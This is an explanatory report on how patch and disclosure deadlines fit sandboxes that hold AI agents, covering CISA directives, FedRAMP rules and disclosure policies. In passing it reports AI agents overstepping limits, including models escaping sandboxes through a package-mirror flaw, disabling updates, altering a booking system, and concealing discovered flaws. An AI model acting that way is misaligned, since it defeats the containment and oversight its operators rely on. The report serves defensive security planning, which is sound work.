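# Patch deadlines when the possible attacker is the AI agent inside the sandbox

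## Known flaws, patches and sandboxes

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Organisations install patches some time after the software maker publishes them, and until they do, an attacker can use the flaw on any machine that still has it. They commonly allow themselves 30 to 90 days. The people who set those limits had in mind an attacker on the internet, who must first find the machine and get to it. Many machines now also run AI agents, which act on their own inside a sandbox, an enclosure made of ordinary software. When a flaw is found in that software, the possible attacker is already on the machine.

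### Agents and the reason for enclosing them

An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools to carry out a task. To repair a program for a developer, it reads the files, changes some of them, runs the tests, fetches a missing software package and tries again, often without a person approving each step. The cyber security agencies of five countries describe agents similarly in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and add that they should not need continuous human intervention.

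An outsider can make an agent do harm by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that it reads, which is called prompt injection. An agent can also pursue its goal in a way that nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force reboots. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later cited a smaller case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

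Better models do not remove this worry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that some Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task.

Asking a human to approve every step turned out to be a weak remedy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this at first, and users approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention the more of them they saw. So the company put most of its effort into limiting what the agent can reach. The usual way to do this is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that "limits what the agent can read, write, and modify", according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around models.

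A strong sandbox also lets operators watch the agent less closely. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could work freely within the sandbox's bounds. With less oversight, a flaw in the sandbox is more dangerous.

*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a sandbox for Apple computers, cites anecdotal evidence that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox. Patching sandboxes does not help these users, because the agent runs directly on their machines.

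### What the boundary consists of

The host is the machine and operating system that a sandbox runs on. The sandbox boundary is the software that keeps the agent in, and its parts depend on the sandbox's design.

The most common design is the container, a set of ordinary processes on the host. The host's kernel restricts what these processes can see and use. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program goes through it for memory, files and devices. All the containers on a machine share that one kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which presents a design for running agents on the container management system Kubernetes, states that a single kernel flaw is therefore enough for an escape. The University of Cambridge's guide to agent sandboxes tells its developers that such escapes have happened in practice.

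*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes two mature options for operators who want stronger isolation. One is gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the host's kernel and handles most requests itself, so less of the host's kernel is exposed. It slows down work that makes many such requests. The other is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates virtual machines and keeps them separate. A stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly is called a microVM. Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, runs each agent in a microVM. Its *Isolation layers* lists five layers of protection: the hypervisor, the network, the engine that manages containers, the workspace and a proxy for credentials.

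Which flaws matter depends on the sandbox's design. Suppose a flaw in the Linux kernel lets any program take full control of that kernel. On a container host, this is a flaw in the sandbox boundary. Inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the agent control of the guest kernel (the simulated computer's own kernel), but the agent must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine in one of its products and says that two of them, which work from outside the guest kernel, would survive if an agent took full control of the guest. The host of a virtual machine still needs kernel patches, because KVM, the usual hypervisor on Linux, is part of the host's kernel.

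Every service that the sandbox can reach is part of its boundary. An agent with no connections is of little use, so operators open a few. They often provide a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public software packages, so that the agent can install what it needs without reaching the internet. After an outsider showed that data could leave through an address Anthropic had approved, the company came to see every function behind a permitted address as open to attack. Anthropic writes that the hypervisor and the other long-established parts had been dependable, but a proxy it had built itself failed. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package mirror.

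Two incidents are a small sample, but in both the weak part was a service, while discussions of sandbox escapes tend to be about kernels. A home-made proxy usually has no entry in public lists of flaws and no supplier to ship fixes, so a patching routine that works from those lists will miss it.

A sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file tools still run directly on the host. It also says that isolation of any kind reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk.

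These parts are all ordinary software, and the Linux kernel shows how common flaws in such software are. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public list of known software flaws. Kernel developers explain in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because of where the kernel sits in a system, and that often nobody can tell whether a bug is exploitable at the time it is fixed. They therefore assign a CVE to any bug fix they identify as a possible security matter. In July 2026 a discussion on oss-security, a mailing list for people who secure open-source software, was titled "432 Linux kernel CVEs". Jan Schaumann wrote there that the onslaught shows it is not feasible to prioritise individual kernel changes (quoted in Alsawaf, 2026, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*). The kernel developers concede that many CVEs will be irrelevant to any one machine,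 which uses only a small part of the code, but they leave it to the user to work out which, and advise taking all released changes together. An operator can rarely tell in advance which fix matters to a sandbox.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

According to the *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, someone has to find a flaw, someone has to write a patch, and the patch has to be delivered to the machines and installed. The dates below are for an invented flaw in the Linux kernel, on a host that runs agents in containers. A programmer had introduced the flaw by mistake three years earlier.

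| Date | Event | Who can know of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher finds the flaw | The researcher |
| 4 March | The researcher reports it privately to the kernel developers | The researcher and a few developers |
| 25 March | The developers put a fix into the public source code | Anyone who studies the change |
| 2 April | The fix is in a stable kernel release, and the developers announce a CVE | Everyone |
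| 9 April | The Linux distribution publishes an updated kernel package | Everyone |
| 4 May | The operator installs the package and reboots the host | Everyone |

The disclosure deadline is the end of the time a researcher gives the software's maker before publishing a flaw. In this example, if the researcher allows 90 days from the report, the deadline falls on 2 June, long after the fix. Until the fix is public, the flaw is under embargo, which means the few people who know about it keep it secret while the developers prepare the fix.

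The remediation deadline is the longest time a rule allows the operator to take to install a fix or otherwise remove the flaw. If the rule gives 30 days from the day the package appears, the deadline is 9 May, and the operator, who installs on 4 May, meets it five days early. If the rule counted from the announcement instead, the deadline would be 2 May and the operator would miss it.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine. It matters because a public fix points to the flaw it removes, and anyone can compare the code before and after. Here the gap runs from 25 March to 4 May, which is 40 days. There was no package to install for the first 15 days, and the operator counted only the remaining 25. Even an operator who installs every kernel package within three days would have a patch gap of 18 days for this flaw.

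Real gaps have the same two parts, in varying proportions. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release that carried it to users. Users could not have shortened that delay by updating promptly. With Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that the paper puts on the faster side of current practice, the delay comes after release. It takes about seven days for 90% of an organisation's devices to be offered a patch, and a reboot is forced only on day 11. Linux distributions add another step. The kernel package that Debian (2026) issued for its stable version on 30 April was numbered 6.12.85 and included the kernel developers' updates from 6.12.75 onward. Its oldest fixes had therefore been public through ten further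 kernel releases.

Not every flaw passes through all these stages. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates the moment a fix is ready from the moment the public learns of the flaw, whereas older models recorded only the fix's release. It does so because a company that runs its own software as a service can install a fix as soon as it is ready and tell nobody. When an operator rents sandboxes from a cloud provider, the provider does the patching and the operator may never hear of the flaw.

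CERT/CC also records when someone publishes a working exploit and when someone observes an attack, and it treats neither as the cause of the other. Private exploits are hard to observe, so outsiders nearly always infer their existence from one of those two events. Time-to-exploit, the usual measure of attackers' speed, has the same limit because it runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first observed exploitation. It is negative if the exploitation came first.

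### What "known but unpatched" can mean

Before acting on a known, unpatched flaw in a host, an operator needs to know which of three quite different conditions the flaw is in.

A known flaw may have been reported privately but not yet fixed, like the invented flaw from 4 to 25 March. The operator has nothing to install and normally does not know that anything is wrong. A scan for CVE numbers would not help, because the kernel developers normally assign a number only once a fix is in a stable kernel. Secrecy protects the host, and the disclosure deadline limits how long it lasts. If the deadline runs out before the fix is ready, the flaw becomes public with no patch, and the operator has only interim measures, such as switching off the faulty feature or pausing the agents, to reduce the danger until a patch arrives.

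From 25 March to 9 April, the fix was in the source code but the distribution had not yet packaged it. A determined operator could have built a new kernel from the source, but would also have had to do the distribution's testing. For the first eight of those days, the change was public but nobody had announced that it concerned security.

The package was available but not installed from 9 April to 4 May. The operator controls this interval, and a remediation deadline like the one in the example covers only this interval. There are good reasons for some of the delay, since a new kernel may break something and rebooting a host stops every sandbox on it.

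An N-day is a flaw that is public, usually with a fix, but still unpatched on some machines. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before its maker knows of it or has fixed it.

In the fourth state, the defenders do not know that the flaw exists. The invented flaw spent three years in this state, far longer than in the other three combined. No remediation deadline applies here, because even a rule requiring installation within an hour would have no event to start the countdown. The flaw that OpenAI's models used was of this kind. Defenders also cannot count on the agent that finds such a flaw to report it. The five countries' guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, lists concealing discovered vulnerabilities among the deceptive behaviours of agents.

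Any patch deadline depends on an estimate of how long a flaw can stay open before someone exploits it, and the usual estimates are for attackers outside the machine. If the agent itself might exploit the flaw, which of these intervals is safe: the three years before anyone noticed it, the 21 days of embargo, the 15 days when the fix was public but no package existed, or the 25 days when the package was available but the operator had not installed it?

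## Deadlines for installing fixes

The usual deadlines for installing fixes range from two days to about six months. They reflect how fast operators can install fixes as much as how fast attackers can act, because an organisation with thousands of machines can install only so many fixes at once.

### The American directives of 2019 and 2021

The US government published its patch deadlines with the reasons for them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding operational directives (BODs), which civilian federal agencies must follow. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt.

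A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on their internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it in 2019 and allowed 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for "high" flaws, the next grade down. The grades came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The count began when CISA's scanner first detected the flaw on a machine.

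CISA gave two reasons for halving the limit from 30 days to 15. Reports from government and industry indicated that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after discovery. Agencies had also coped with the 30-day limit, and the number of overdue critical flaws had fallen substantially under it. The directive contains no estimate of how many more break-ins the 15-day limit would prevent. CISA seems to have picked a shorter limit that agencies could probably meet.

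BOD 19-02 covered only systems that could be reached from the public internet. CISA told agencies that a critical flaw inside their networks was out of scope, but that it hoped local policy would set similar deadlines. CISA ran its scans from outside to see what an attacker would see, so they could not have found flaws that need internal access. CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems* recommended the same 15 days to organisations in general, also for internet-accessible systems.

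CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, applied to internal machines too, but only to flaws that attackers had already used. It created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear remedy exists, such as an update. Agencies then had two weeks to act, or six months if the CVE number dated from before 2021, and CISA could change either limit if the risk was grave. An agency that could not install the fix in time had to take the machine off the network. FedRAMP (2022), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, told providers holding federal information that the directive covered them too.

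CISA made this rule mostly so that agencies would fix the flaws attackers had already exploited before spending time on the thousands that might never be attacked. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all CVEs, and a severity score does not show whether a flaw is one of them.

This is a sensible way to prioritise limited patching work, but its timing is less reassuring. By CISA's figures, attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. A two-week countdown that starts after the first evidence of an attack protects organisations that attackers have not yet reached, but not the first victim.

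An attack also does not start a deadline if the victim never detects it or never tells anyone about it. CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning of good evidence that attackers have used it. That evidence comes from security companies, researchers, other governments and CISA's own work on break-ins. If CISA doubts a report, it waits for more evidence.

### Cloud services, payment cards and two national schemes

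FedRAMP's older, slower scale gave cloud providers 30 days from discovery to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Most providers looked for flaws with a monthly scan. If a flaw became public the day after a scan, nearly a month could pass before the provider discovered it and the count began, so a provider could leave a high-risk flaw open for about 60 days without breaking any rule. FedRAMP (2026) now describes monthly scanning as insufficient.

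Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, requires them to install patches for critical flaws within one month of release. They set their own deadlines for other patches, based on a risk assessment. Companies also rank the flaws, so they largely decide which ones the one-month rule covers. The rule applies to both internet-facing and internal machines.

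Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate needed for many public contracts, requires organisations to install certain updates within 14 days of release. The limit applies to updates that fix flaws the supplier calls critical or high-risk, or that score 7 or more on the CVSS severity scale. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks from the internet.

Australia has the shortest of these limits. The Essential Eight, a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, has three levels of strictness. Its November 2023 edition allows 48 hours to patch online services and the operating systems of internet-facing servers if the supplier rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. Otherwise the limit is two weeks. The two lower levels allow a month for the operating systems of internal servers and workstations, while the strictest level applies the 48-hour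 limit to them as well.

These three schemes count from the release of the fix, normally as the supplier's package, which is stricter than counting from a scan. For the invented kernel flaw in the previous section, the fix entered the public source code on 25 March and the package appeared on 9 April. If the supplier rated the flaw critical, the payment card deadline would be 9 May and the British one 23 April. The Australian deadline would be 11 April for an internet-facing host and 9 May for an internal one at the lower levels. None of these limits covers the 15 days between the public source fix and the package.

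### The four questions of BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both of its earlier directives with one that is much faster for a few flaws and much slower for most. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the reason that attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and put off the rest. CVSS scores no longer set the deadline. For each flaw on each machine, the agency answers four questions with two possible answers each, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the definitions:

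- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if unauthenticated or untrusted parties can get to it over a public network such as the internet. Its physical location does not matter.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the exploitation? The answer is yes only if attackers can reliably automate the whole sequence of finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
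- Does the attacker gain partial or total control? Total means full control of the vulnerable software's behaviour, or access to all the information on the system.

The agency has to work out exposure for itself. CISA publishes answers to the other three questions and says it does so for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the share of CVEs with these ratings at only 45.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings and so stands to gain from gaps in CISA's coverage. But if the figure is roughly right, agencies have to judge automation and control themselves for about half of all CVEs.

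Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations. These are the directive's deadlines for all of them, as CERT/CC sets them out:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
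| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. This deadline has no fixed date, and on a server that nobody plans to rebuild it could be years away.

Forensic triage is a quick examination of a machine to see whether someone has already broken in. CISA's guidance sets a schedule for it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalog, an agency determines whether triage is required. Within a day, it saves any data that would be lost if the machine lost power, such as the contents of memory, and only then installs the critical patches. It spends the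 second day on analysis and must submit a report by the end of the third.

By requiring triage, CISA acknowledges that a patch can come too late, since it does not remove an intruder who is already inside. But CISA requires triage only for flaws in the catalog. If an unlisted flaw gives total control of an exposed machine and attackers can automate its use, the agency running the machine must fix it within three days but need not check whether anyone has already broken in.

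Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that the deadlines are in calendar days, so weekends count. Automox, which sells patching software, explains that the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first. For an unlisted flaw, the start therefore depends on how often the agency checks its machines. Automox adds that an agency must treat a machine as exposed unless it can show otherwise.

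A deadline may also lengthen if the agency takes a server off the internet, or shorten if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

Several published summaries get the table wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every KEV-listed flaw that gives total control in the tier of three days with triage, but the limit is 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. Automox makes the opposite mistake, stating that a listed, automatable flaw giving total control moves to a slower tier when the machine is not exposed, while the table keeps it at three days with triage. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as giving a rule of thumb that does match the table: three or more of the four attributes mean three days. With fewer than three, the number of attributes does not determine the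 deadline, since a KEV listing alone allows 14 days but the combination of automation and total control allows 60 days.

### Whether three days is possible

CISA chose three days partly because it thought agencies could meet that deadline, which Butera said was why it had not picked 24 hours, for example. Deferring other fixes is meant to free the necessary time. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

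Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, a figure CISA itself cites from Verizon's annual breach report.

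Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. CISA was already setting similar deadlines in the summer. ComplianceHub (2026) describes several old flaws that entered the catalog in August. One that attackers can exploit over a network, in Microsoft's SQL Server, got a three-day deadline. Another, in a Linux component called libuser, got two weeks because, according to ComplianceHub, it is "useless to an attacker who has not already landed on the host".

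According to Automox, CISA has promised to review the limits every year and to tighten them if attackers' AI improves. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA encourages everyone to follow it. Tenable and Automox expect companies to adopt it voluntarily, as many did with the KEV catalog.

### A web server flaw put through the questions

In October 2026 CISA gave federal agencies a few days to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let hackers take over government web servers without a password, although the extent of successful attacks was unclear. The report appeared on a Tuesday, two days before the deadline.

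Suppose an agency runs a public website with one of these flaws. Strangers can reach the server, so it is exposed. Attackers have exploited the flaw and a fix exists, so it belongs in the catalog. Taking over the server counts as total control.

It is harder to judge whether an attack can be automated. One that needs no password is probably easy to automate, but the requirements here are the same either way. An exposed machine with a listed flaw that gives total control gets a three-day deadline and a forensic triage. The agency has to save the evidence, install the fix and find out whether anyone has broken in.

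If no one had yet seen an attack using the same flaw, the deadline for the public server would have been three days if attackers could automate the exploitation and 14 days if they could not. For an internal server that only staff can reach, it would have been 60 days if attackers could automate the exploitation and the next system upgrade if they could not.

If attackers cannot automate attacks on a flaw, it can have a deadline of three days or none, even when the software and the control an attacker would gain are the same. The deadline then depends only on where the machine is located and whether CISA knows of an attack on someone else.

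### How FedRAMP adapted the rules

FedRAMP had planned to require cloud providers to adopt new rules on security flaws by June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after BOD 26-04 came out, it moved the deadline up to 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready by then can keep their certificates until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that date, providers that are still not ready will lose their certificates. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lists 24 June as the official launch date of the rules.

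FedRAMP's version is stricter than CISA's on two of the four questions. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. In CISA's table, that assumption would shorten the deadline for an unlisted flaw that gives total control from 14 days to three on an exposed machine, and from the next upgrade to 60 days on an unexposed one. Providers also then know how to treat the many flaws that nobody has rated.

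Providers must also ask whether the flaw itself is likely to be reachable over the internet, whereas CISA asks only whether the machine is exposed. For example, strangers can reach a flaw in an internal server's file-reading software if the server processes files they upload through a public website.

In return, providers get some freedom in how they respond. FedRAMP does not require a full fix if they reduce the danger of a flaw until attackers can no longer automate its use or reach it from the internet, so what this report calls an interim measure can become a lasting one. This makes sense if the danger comes from the internet, because blocking that route removes most of it. It is much less reassuring if the flaw can also be used from inside, because the flaw is still there.

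The exception is flaws in the KEV catalog. In its June notice, FedRAMP tells providers to fix these on CISA's timetable unless they have valid technical reasons not to. Knox, a company that runs certified cloud environments, reads the final rules to mean that providers should fix these flaws by the catalog date even when they have already reduced the danger.

FedRAMP sets its own deadlines for other flaws, ranging from 12 hours to 192 days, according to Anecdotes' *FedRAMP VDR & VER*, which advertises software for complying with them. The 12-hour limit applies to providers in the fastest class, for flaws with the highest impact that attackers can reach from the internet and will probably exploit. The longest limit is slightly longer than the old 180 days. FedRAMP tells providers that these are all maximum times and that they should act "much faster". An operator who meets a deadline complies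 with the rule, but FedRAMP does not promise that waiting that long is safe.

### What the deadlines take for granted

Most of these rules are based on a common picture of an attack, in which a stranger on the internet searches for machines with a certain flaw and breaks into them. Other people notice and raise the alarm, and everyone who has not been hit hurries to install the fix. Many real attacks fit this picture, and each part of it has influenced the deadlines.

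CISA's approach starts with an attacker outside the network. Its scanners looked at agencies from the internet, and its exposure question still concerns access over public networks. Carpenter, who welcomes the new directive, reasons that attackers do exploit further flaws once they are inside a network, but "the vast majority of exploitation happens on public-facing systems". That may well be true across many organisations, but an operator cannot judge how risky one particular internal machine is from how often each kind of machine is attacked in general. CISA also knew about the second stage of attacks, since BOD 22-01 describes attackers who get a foothold through one minor flaw and then use others to gain more control.

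The attacker is also after many victims. An exploit that works automatically against thousands of machines endangers a government more than one that takes a week of skilled work per target, so most of the deadlines are shorter when an exploit can be automated. Automation matters less to the owner of a single machine that an attacker has already chosen, because the attacker needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to search for targets.

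A flaw enters CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog only after someone else has been attacked and reported it. In BOD 26-04, a KEV listing cuts the deadline from 60 days to three for an automatable flaw that gives total control of an unexposed machine. Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Garrity writes that VulnCheck often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before a flaw enters the catalog. That claim also helps sell VulnCheck's services, but a catalog that requires reliable evidence will always lag behind the attacks, especially when an attacker uses a flaw once, quietly, against one target.

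Finally, the rules are looser for machines that strangers cannot reach. BOD 19-02 left them out, and the Essential Eight gives them a month at its lower levels. In BOD 26-04, the limit for an unlisted flaw on an unexposed machine is never shorter than 60 days, and it doesn't depend on whether an attacker would gain partial or total control.

Payment card companies and organisations at the strictest Australian level do not get this concession for critical flaws, so granting it is a choice rather than a technical necessity. It is sensible for an ordinary internal server, because the programs on it belong to the organisation and its staff. CISA's four questions do not cover who or what is already running commands on the machine.

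## Deadlines for publishing flaws

The best-known 90-day limit in computer security is a disclosure deadline, which pressures software makers to write a fix. Operators don't have to meet it. People easily confuse it with a remediation deadline, partly because those can also be 90 days. FedRAMP's older scale, for example, gave cloud providers 90 days to fix a moderate flaw.

### How the two deadlines add up

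Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, divides patching into six stages in *How to fix a bug in a fix* (2026). The software's maker checks the report and assigns it to a developer, writes the fix and tests it. Sometimes another company, such as a mobile carrier, has to approve the update. Users then install it, and they may have to restart the machine before it takes effect. A disclosure deadline starts with the report, so the maker's stages use up most of it. A remediation deadline covers only the installation and the restart.

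Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the kernel of a machine that hosts sandboxes, and the maker needs all 90 days to fix it. The machine is not exposed to the internet, nobody has reported an attack, and attackers could automate the exploitation. An operator who follows CISA's directive may then take another 60 days to install the fix. The flaw can stay on the machine for 150 days after the report without anyone breaking the rules, and for the last 60 of those days anyone could read how it works. If attackers could not automate the exploitation, the operator could wait for the next system upgrade, and the total time would have no fixed limit.

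Many makers finish the fix well before the deadline, and the finder then has to decide whether to publish at once or wait while users install it.

### The main policies

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" policy. As announced in Willis (2021), if a maker fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited a further 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

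Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced this with a single deadline counted from the day of the report. The deadline is now 90 days, and it will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero will publish on that day whether the maker fixed the flaw in the first week or has not fixed it at all. It tried much the same rule in 2020, but with a 14-day grace period, which the new policy lacks. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that are already public and makers who ask for publication. Project Zero will also make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

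Other finders have set different deadlines. CERT/CC has for many years published flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers, has allowed the makers 120 days.

AI developers have become finders too, because their models now discover many flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. The policy itself, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows an extra 14 days if the maker asks for them and is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic normally holds back the full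 technical details until 30 days after a patch is available.

OpenAI has no fixed deadline for publishing flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it keeps reports private by default and usually waits for the maker's consent to publish. It reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, the maker does not act or attackers are exploiting the flaw.

The invented kernel flaw from the first section shows how much these numbers matter. The researcher reported it on 4 March, the fix was in a stable kernel on 2 April, the distribution released its package on 9 April, and the operator installed it on 4 May.

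| Policy | Limit | Latest normal publication date |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | 2 May |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | 2 June |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days | 3 May |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | 3 April |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 18 April |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 2 July |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 (high or critical flaw) | 30 days, or the patch if sooner; full details 30 days after the patch | 2 April; full details 2 May |
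| OpenAI | None | None |

When a maker fixes a flaw quickly, Project Zero's current rule withholds the details for a month longer than the old rule did. By 2028, however, Project Zero would publish the details of this flaw six days before the operator had any package to install, instead of after.

### Linux, where the embargo is shortest

For containers, the most important part of the sandbox boundary is the host's kernel. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page gives about seven days as the normal time from report to disclosure, and the kernel developers have never allowed themselves close to 90.

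The distributions, which turn kernel fixes into packages, coordinate on a private mailing list called linux-distros. A post on the oss-sec mailing list says that whoever reports a flaw to linux-distros must publish it within 14 days, "regardless of whether a patch is available or not". According to a proposed change to the kernel's documentation, archived on Patchew, the kernel team's occasional embargoes start when a fix is available, but the distributions' embargo starts with the first message to their list. If the researcher in the example had reported the flaw to linux-distros on 25 March, they would have had to publish it by 8 April, a day before the package was ready.

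In May 2026 the kernel developers went further for flaws found with AI. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports new documentation under which such findings should "be treated as public", because several researchers tend to find them at the same time. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had proposed a flat rule that any security bug found by AI "is public", in a message that Peisach (2026) reproduces in *Documentation*.

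An operator could therefore read about a kernel flaw before anyone has written a fix. The most dangerous flaws may be an exception. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* says that the developers keep their private list for urgent, easily exploited flaws that affect many users and give an attacker higher privileges, and that nobody should post exploit code in public. Many flaws that would let an agent escape a container fit that description, but somebody has to recognise them on the day of the report, and kernel developers concede that they often cannot.

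### The argument over secrecy

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells developers to keep a flaw's details private until a fixed version exists, because publishing earlier would give every attacker the details while users still have no fix to install.

Those who favour early publication reason that attackers may already know about the flaw. According to Google (2010), they argue that publication lets users take precautions at once and pushes software makers to fix flaws faster, which leaves attackers with fewer flaws at any given time. An operator who hears of an unfixed kernel flaw can at least pause the agents or move them into virtual machines. Google noted at the time that there was no consensus on which policy kept users safer.

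Both arguments depend on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw during the embargo. Secrecy does users almost no harm if a second discovery is very unlikely, but if one is likely, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw.

AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anyone with a similar model and budget can repeat it. Anthropic now sees more cases in which different finders report the same flaw, and gives this as the main reason for dropping the 90-day limit. Silvanovich and the kernel developers make the same point from their own experience.

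All three handle a great many reports, so their agreement is some evidence. But none gives a rate, and without one nobody can work out whether 30 days is better than 45 or 60. Silvanovich says fairly openly that the schedule, which she calls "challenging but realistic", was based on what makers can manage. CISA chose its three-day limit in much the same way.

The makers that Project Zero consulted were mainly afraid that a sudden cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still improving their processes. They also objected that developers might put Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws that had no deadline, and that a maker that could not meet the limit might stop trying.

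The history of two flaws in PHP, apparently the ones that CISA gave federal agencies a few days to fix in October, suggests that the main worry is justified. Wiz, a security company, reported the flaws to the PHP developers on 24 August 2026, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. The developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. A 30-day limit would have run out on 23 September, two days after the acknowledgement and four weeks before the fix. Even with Anthropic's 14-day extension, the details of a flaw that let strangers take over web servers would have been public for two weeks with no patch. A firm limit might have made the developers answer sooner, but if it had not, it would have put other people's servers at risk.

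The finders disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Anthropic gives makers less time for serious flaws, on the usual assumption that these do the most damage. Silvanovich gives every flaw the same limit, because severity affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. Both points are true, and which of them should set the limit depends on whether makers have enough people to fix everything at once, which most currently don't.

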